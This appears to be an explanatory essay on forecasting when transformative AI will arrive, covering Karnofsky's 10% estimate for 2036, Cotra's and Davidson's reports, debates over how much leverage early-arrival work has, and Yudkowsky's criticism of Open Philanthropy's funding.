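Suppose early arrival has a 10% chance, and work matters five times as much if it happens. Early arrival then gets only 36% of the weight, but early-arrival work is still the better choice if it would be more than about 44% as useful as late-arrival work in the case where AI arrives late.

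Delaney makes a related argument in *What timelines to act on* (2026). If AI arrives later than people prepared for, they will have time to make a new plan, but not if it arrives earlier. He notes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes years and can't be left until the end. He leans towards acting as though AI will arrive on the date by which one gives it a 30% chance of arriving, though he calls this very simplistic and thinks people should specialise. Someone inside an AI company, unlike a school pupil, is well placed to help if AI comes soon.

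Greenblatt gave no measurements of carry-over, and two of his arguments are in tension. The more precisely a project fits today's companies and methods, the less of it is likely to remain useful if either changes. A technique for monitoring current language models might be very useful in 2028 and obsolete by 2040. General skills, professional contacts and a habit of working quickly should last longer, so he may be right that the people doing this work will still be useful later, even where he is wrong about their results.

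One reader doubted that a focus on early arrival does so little harm if AI comes late. This reader argued that Anthropic and other companies had used the belief that AI was coming soon to justify building it themselves, and had thereby brought it closer. Someone replied that Greenblatt's advice was not aimed at employees of AI companies, who this person thought had no power to slow the companies down. A third participant pointed out that employees choose to work there, and that the argument also applies to people who fund such companies in the hope of reducing risk. In the table's terms, carry-over can be negative, because a project that speeds up AI may leave the world worse off in the scenarios where it would otherwise have had more time.

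Another commenter disputed Ord's claim that people working on AI risk were already hedging strongly. This commenter thought too many of them were trying to make AI safe and too few were trying to delay it, even though safety work is less likely to succeed if AI arrives early.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours that summer, Ord gave something close to an answer to Greenblatt. He agreed that early arrival deserves extra weight, and said that neglecting it, especially by governments, was the bigger mistake. But he objected to blanket advice, saying that someone who needs a year of training before switching to AI policy should not give up because they are told that only work with results within 12 months is worthwhile.

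### Different goals have different leverage

Greenblatt was fairly sympathetic to one counterargument, although he did not accept it. The counterargument is that much of the work might aim to improve a future with AI, beyond preventing a disaster, and that such work might have more leverage if AI arrives late.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, develops this idea. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing AI from seizing control is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Improving the future in other ways, such as by preventing a small group from using AI to take power, is worth more if people are likely to keep control of AI. A project's leverage therefore depends on how well other people solve the problems it doesn't address.

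Taylor and MacAskill estimated how good the future would be for each arrival date if AI did not take over. By Taylor's estimates, it would be 29% better with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, and by MacAskill's, 54% better. On MacAskill's figures, lowering the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as lowering it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both scored 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect China and other authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

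| Kind of effort | Arrival dates with the most leverage |
|---|---|
| Experienced people working directly on preventing an AI takeover | The early part of the next 2 to 10 years |
| Funding for preventing an AI takeover | The later part of the next 2 to 10 years |
| Improving the future if AI does not take over | More than 10 years away |

Funders differ from researchers here because a large sum takes years to spend well, while a researcher can start work right away. Taylor and MacAskill warned that they might rank the options differently if they repeated their estimates on another day. The distinction between kinds of work seems more reliable than their numbers, and it makes a single leverage figure for early arrival hard to defend.

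### What would settle the split

A better forecast would resolve only part of this disagreement. The estimates of relative probability that Cotton-Barratt collected differed by a factor of ten. The product of the other two ratios in his first model differs by a factor of almost 130 between the highest and lowest estimates. Combining extremes exaggerates the spread, but there was still more to learn about leverage than about dates. He asked for better estimates of all these numbers. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists a recommended grant of $119,670 for his project on uncertainty and priorities in AI safety.

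A decade later, Delaney wrote that the likelihood of each timeline had still received far more attention than how much people could achieve in it. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin weights each period first by its share of the important decisions about AI, using figures Greenblatt had endorsed, and then by leverage.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Assumed leverage | Share of the final weight |
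|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

He applied this to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy that would start in 2027 and make the person 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. The degree is worthwhile on the first set of shares but not on the last. If a person's impact in each period is proportional to the period's weight, the degree stops being worthwhile once the leverage before 2029 exceeds about 1.2. Levin's figure of 3 came from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he said it might well be totally wrong.

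A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a table with particular kinds of work as rows, possible arrival periods as columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Such a table would also need an estimate of carry-over, meaning how much of a project's value would remain if AI arrived in a different period than the one it was planned for. Researchers could begin estimating carry-over by counting how much of the safety work written for the AI systems of ten years ago people still use.

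## Whether the 10% framing led to good decisions

In December 2025 Yudkowsky and several people who knew Open Philanthropy well argued about whether its beliefs about AI, including Karnofsky's 10% estimate, had led it to act sensibly. They couldn't appeal to the outcome, because transformative AI had not arrived, and even in 2036 the outcome will be weak evidence for or against a claim of "at least 10%".

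### Scoring a probability floor

Suppose that in 2016 one forecaster gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, another gave it 1%, and a listener thought each equally likely to have the right number. If it doesn't arrive by then, the listener's confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50% to 52%, because the first gave that outcome 90% and the second gave it 99%. If it does arrive, the listener should be about 91% sure that the first forecaster was right, because the first gave that outcome ten times the probability the second did.

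Karnofsky's "at least 10%" is harder to score than a single probability. Transformative AI arriving by 2036 would favour a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by five to one, but "at least 10%" covers both. He can therefore claim some credit if it arrives by then and would lose almost none if it doesn't. Only a long record of such claims could show whether he sets his minimums too high.

People could test another part of the claim sooner, because Karnofsky had also predicted that a very thorough investigation would produce an estimate of 10% or more. He described findings that would lower his own estimate but set no date for revisiting it. Some later forecasters do better on this. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a tentative plan to revise its forecasts every quarter. It reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers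 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and it lists the reasons, so a reader can check whether each one justified the change.

The 20-year window reached its midpoint in May 2026, and by the end of that year AI did not clearly fit any of the three descriptions in Karnofsky's definition. It had come much closer to the first, which requires AI that can develop a world-changing technology without human help. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Progress in mathematics was more dramatic. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate computation,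 which Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI followed in November. But most new technologies, unlike proofs, require laboratory work. Karnofsky's second description covers most of the world's jobs or wages, and much of that work is physical. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil did not expect AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027. The first description also depends on which technology people later credit with the change, so it may be impossible to tell whether a system has met it until years afterwards.

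### Full forecasts from the same funder

Open Philanthropy's staff later did some of the research that Karnofsky had lacked in 2016, and their work again included median dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report compared the computing power needed to train transformative AI with the computation brains do. Her colleague Tom Davidson published a report in 2021 that used almost no information about AI itself. He included 2036 as one of his dates so that readers could compare his result with the 2016 claim. Karnofsky drew on both reports in his 2021 Cold Takes post.

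| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | About 15% | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2021 | 8% | After 2100, if ever |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | More than 10% | About 2060 |

Cotra's and Davidson's medians differ by more than fifty years, but their figures for 2036 differ only by a factor of two. A funder asking whether the chance by 2036 was around 10% would have got much the same answer from either.

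Davidson's 8% is slightly below Karnofsky's floor, but it leaves out most of the evidence Karnofsky relied on. Davidson estimated the chance that should be assigned by someone who knew only how long people had been trying to build such AI, how many researchers and how much computing power they had used, and that they had not yet succeeded. Laplace's rule, applied to the 65 years from the field's beginning in 1956 to 2021, gives a 19% chance of success in the next 15 years. Davidson's central estimate was lower, rising only to 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

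Karnofsky's own figure hardly seemed to change between 2016 and 2021, but the period it covered had shrunk from 20 years to 15. With a constant yearly chance, a 10% probability over 20 years falls to 7.6% once five years pass without transformative AI. Staying above 10% was therefore a small move towards earlier dates. In late 2021, Karnofsky said he could sympathise with someone who gave 40% or 50% by 2036, but not with anyone who gave less than 10% or more than 50%.

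These reports also fixed a weakness of the 2016 post, which had relied on private conversations that readers had no access to. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that when he and his colleagues first took their arguments to AI researchers and economists, the arguments were too vague for anyone to refute. They wrote the reports partly to give critics something specific to dispute, and they considered outside experts' reviews. He admitted that the discussion was small and insular, but thought it would be a mistake to wait for an academic field to form, which could take decades.

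### Where Cotra's median went wrong

Yudkowsky's complaint was mostly about Cotra's median. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains the basic method behind it. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI and how quickly developers' access to computing power was growing, then worked out when they could afford enough. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

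The difficult part was estimating the number of operations. Cotra spread her probability across six comparisons. One, based on what a human brain computes while a person grows up, implied about 10^28 operations with the methods of 2020. Another, based on everything animal brains had computed over the course of evolution, implied about 10^41, which is ten trillion times as many.

She also had to guess how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation required. The main study she used found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved about every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the comparison, and capped the total improvement. Over the 16 years to 2036, halving every three years reduces the requirement about 40-fold, while halving every 16 months with no cap reduces it about 4,000-fold.

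In the essay's audio version on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale, but says her conclusion was about twenty years too late. Matthew Barnett, however, thought 2050 was still a reasonable median for transformative AI as Cotra had defined it. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he pointed out that she meant software able to raise the world economy's growth rate tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. His own median was about 2045.

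Some years earlier, Kokotajlo had replaced each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with the one he found most plausible and got a median of about 2030. He considered his later work a continuation of hers. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, its users should admit that their intuitions came before the numbers. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a post on LessWrong, agrees with Yudkowsky about the method, arguing that estimating the necessary computation is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

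That is a strong objection to using Cotra's median as a planning date, but it matters less for the near-term probability, since that is above 10% by 2036 under both her numbers and Kokotajlo's.

### The man in the expensive suit

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked people to refute criticisms of Open Philanthropy that he had been making in private, because he felt guilty that nobody had had the chance to answer them. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford in particular, had underestimated how soon AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He also believed that these views had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had publicly promoted them over saner ones.

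Yudkowsky's examples were Cotra's report, whose median forecast for transformative AI was 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the outlook these two reports represented.

He said beforehand that he would change his mind if somebody showed that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial amounts of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that staff could disagree freely in discussion would not be enough, and neither would public statements conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He considered such statements one of the main ways the movement had done damage.

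To explain why, he asked readers to imagine a steamship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. He adds that there is a 25% chance this would cause real harm, such as many passengers having to swim to their next destination.

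A 10% chance of early transformative AI should alarm people who had ruled it out and reassure people who were already acting as if it were likely. Karnofsky wrote for the first group. He recalled in his reply that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had felt like a big bet on early AI compared with what most people implicitly thought. Yudkowsky was concerned with the second group, the few who had begun to listen to him.

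Readers of the comparison also know that the ship is sinking, which makes the man's probabilities sound absurd. Nobody in 2016 had that kind of knowledge about AI. A commenter called titotal made this point about the whole charge, arguing that nobody can yet say the estimates were bad because neither AGI nor the predicted ruin has happened.

Another participant tried to score the two sides anyway. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made a not entirely serious bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. From this and a later remark, the participant inferred that Yudkowsky's median date for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone was 2028 to 2030, and guessed that Cotra's would have been about 2056. By this estimate, Yudkowsky did better if such AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra did better if it arrives later. The participant gave a 55% chance that it arrives before 2037,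 which puts Yudkowsky only slightly ahead. Yudkowsky objected that he had mostly told people they didn't know the date, and that saying "I don't know" is better than saying something wrong.

### What people at Oxford expected

The charge looks wrong about Oxford's timelines. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, MacAskill wrote that Ord's median date in 2017 had been about 15 years away. Ord then provided better evidence from that year, when he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their full distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

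The middle of these is 2034. Six of the eight people gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035, which is at least five times Karnofsky's 10% floor. Ord chose well-known staff, and his group did not include Bostrom, so the exercise doesn't represent everyone at Oxford. MacAskill said his own views on timelines had been wrong. None of this shows who controlled Open Philanthropy's money, but MacAskill also remembered that many people at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

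### Where the money was aimed

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending was aimed at scenarios where AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous than the beliefs Yudkowsky had described would suggest. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence, and some also thought them more likely than the published reports implied. As evidence, Shlegeris pointed to Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% estimate was needed to give AI such a high priority.

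Shlegeris added that asking which belief was "in control" can be misleading. A funder can give early arrival a low probability and still spend most of its money on that scenario, because it also weights scenarios by leverage. He thought Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety would have looked completely different if it had done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was more than 30 years away and unlikely to be disastrous.

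A researcher who had worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, apparently Rohin Shah, accepted more of Yudkowsky's description. He agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's view around 2020. But like Shlegeris, and for the same reason, he thought this had made little difference to its grants for technical research. He regarded the decision to act on a chance of AGI within two decades as one of the organisation's greatest strengths between 2016 and 2020, when almost everyone else believed, or behaved as though they believed, that AGI was a long way off.

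These witnesses are informed and broadly agree. But Shlegeris said he had backed up only some of his claims with evidence, and the 2016 statement shows only what Karnofsky intended. Their shared premise is also open to question, since Taylor and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, have argued that early arrival isn't obviously easier to influence.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought a funder that tells researchers AI is probably far away and probably safe, but that it will pay for some papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. Researchers with more urgent views would be less likely to receive money, and grantees would know which opinions were welcome. But when the former Berkeley researcher, whose centre Open Philanthropy had funded, asked an Open Philanthropy employee what they believed about some question, the employee refused to answer for fear that grantees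 would copy the funder's opinions. He found this frustrating, and acknowledged that researchers might have conformed anyway.

### Good predictions and good decisions

Karnofsky conceded a good deal in his reply. By December 2025 he thought transformative AI was more than 50% likely by 2036, and even by about 2031. His estimate for 2036 was still above the earlier 10% floor, but it now exceeded the 50% ceiling too. He thought his earlier timelines might well count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. His new view was also outside the range he could sympathise with four years before.

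A large revision doesn't prove that the original number was careless. A consistent forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance should expect to reach 50% at some later point no more than one time in five. If forecasters reached 50% more often than that, and the event followed half of those times, it would happen more than 10% of the time. Karnofsky's rise was therefore somewhat surprising if he started near 10%, but not if he started near 40%. He gave only a minimum of 10%, so we can't tell which he believed.

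Part of his defense was that he knew of very few people who had made equally specific forecasts that looked more accurate, though he credited Kokotajlo with having been closer to the truth in an earlier exchange between them. More recent forecasts support his point. Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of the groups had expected AI to advance too slowly, with superforecasters further off than AI experts.

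But Karnofsky mainly argued that a bad prediction doesn't show that the decision was bad. Forecasting takes a lot of work, and he often wanted to do only as much as a decision needed. He compared himself to a financial trader, who must decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk, but puts much less effort into estimating a full probability distribution for its future price. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action.

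He also said that he had planned for much shorter timelines than he expected. Between 2016 and 2022, while he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what the organization should do if it had ten, five or three years. He wanted to make sure it was already doing the most important things in each case.

A higher probability could still have led to a larger programme, even if the kind of work stayed the same. Karnofsky replied that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them had wanted more money for technical alignment research and less effort on policy. Some had treated the amount of money given away as a number to maximise, and he did not wish Open Philanthropy had done the same, even if AGI turned out to be a year away. He accepted that Open Philanthropy might have made bad decisions, but thought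 critics should then focus on which decisions were bad and why.

This is a fair standard, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because they can see a published forecast much more easily than the options a funder rejected. It also gives forecasts less importance than Karnofsky did in 2016.

The debate that Patel hosted in November 2026 is a newer example of people agreeing that action was needed despite giving different probabilities. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge and that the world needed a serious plan on either estimate.

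### Two decisions in dispute

Yudkowsky thought long timelines had governed MIRI's chances, and Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI is a useful test of that charge. According to a participant in the discussion, Open Philanthropy said in its account of the grant that it could have given anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lower figure because of what a larger one would signal. The same person had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. If this is right, MIRI did lose money because Open Philanthropy was cautious, but the caution was about reputation, and a shorter median timeline would not necessarily have removed it.

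A larger grant might not have been better. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, noted that MIRI had planned for years to have a small team build a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people. More money in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at this, which the commenter considered very poor strategy.

Other critics think the 10% estimate led people to do too much. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* disputed the claim that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was more than enough to justify effective altruists' efforts. The commenter argued that money and talent spent on AI safety might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations, and that some strategies adopted in the name of safety, such as racing China to build advanced AI, might also increase the danger. Predicting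 the date more accurately would not resolve either objection, because both concern the action threshold, specifically what was given up to do the work and whether it reduced the risk at all.

### What records could show

Shlegeris's claim about funding is the easiest to check. Someone could sort Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2016 to 2022 by whether each made sense mainly if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, mainly if it arrived later, or either way. Reasons written down at the time of each decision would be much better evidence than explanations given in 2025, because almost any grant can look like preparation for early arrival in hindsight. Karnofsky's exercises for ten, five and three years should also have left documents that show whether any grant changed as a result.

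The public list of grants is not enough to judge whether the framing led to good decisions. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's three advisers in 2016, commissioned forecasts of AI progress. One participant searched the list for them and concluded that Open Philanthropy probably hadn't funded them. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the payment wasn't listed under his name because it went directly to the forecasting company Hypermind.

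Unsuccessful applications would help test Yudkowsky's suspicion about conformity. His suspicion would gain support if researchers with short timelines applied as often as others but received funding less often. It would also gain support if grantees moved towards Open Philanthropy's published estimates after receiving funding and unfunded researchers didn't.

His charge about Open Philanthropy's public influence also has to be checked against the dates. Davidson's later report on how quickly AI might take off, which implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT. A cynic might suspect that Open Philanthropy had held it back until such views were respectable. Someone who worked on the model replied that its basic argument existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT's release. Dated drafts could confirm this,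 but they would not satisfy Yudkowsky's test, because nobody stakes their reputation on an unpublished draft.

The harm described in the story of the ship is the hardest to establish. Yudkowsky agreed that it depends on what would have happened without Open Philanthropy. He doubted that Open Philanthropy had made people take the danger more seriously, and thought only ChatGPT had done that. But without Open Philanthropy, people might have listened to other prestigious forecasters who were even less alarmed. Cotra's 2020 report had projected a $1 billion training run by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. Nobody in the discussion produced a memo in which a donor or official cited Cotra's median as a reason to wait, which would be evidence for Yudkowsky, or cited the 10% as a reason to start,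 which would be evidence against him.
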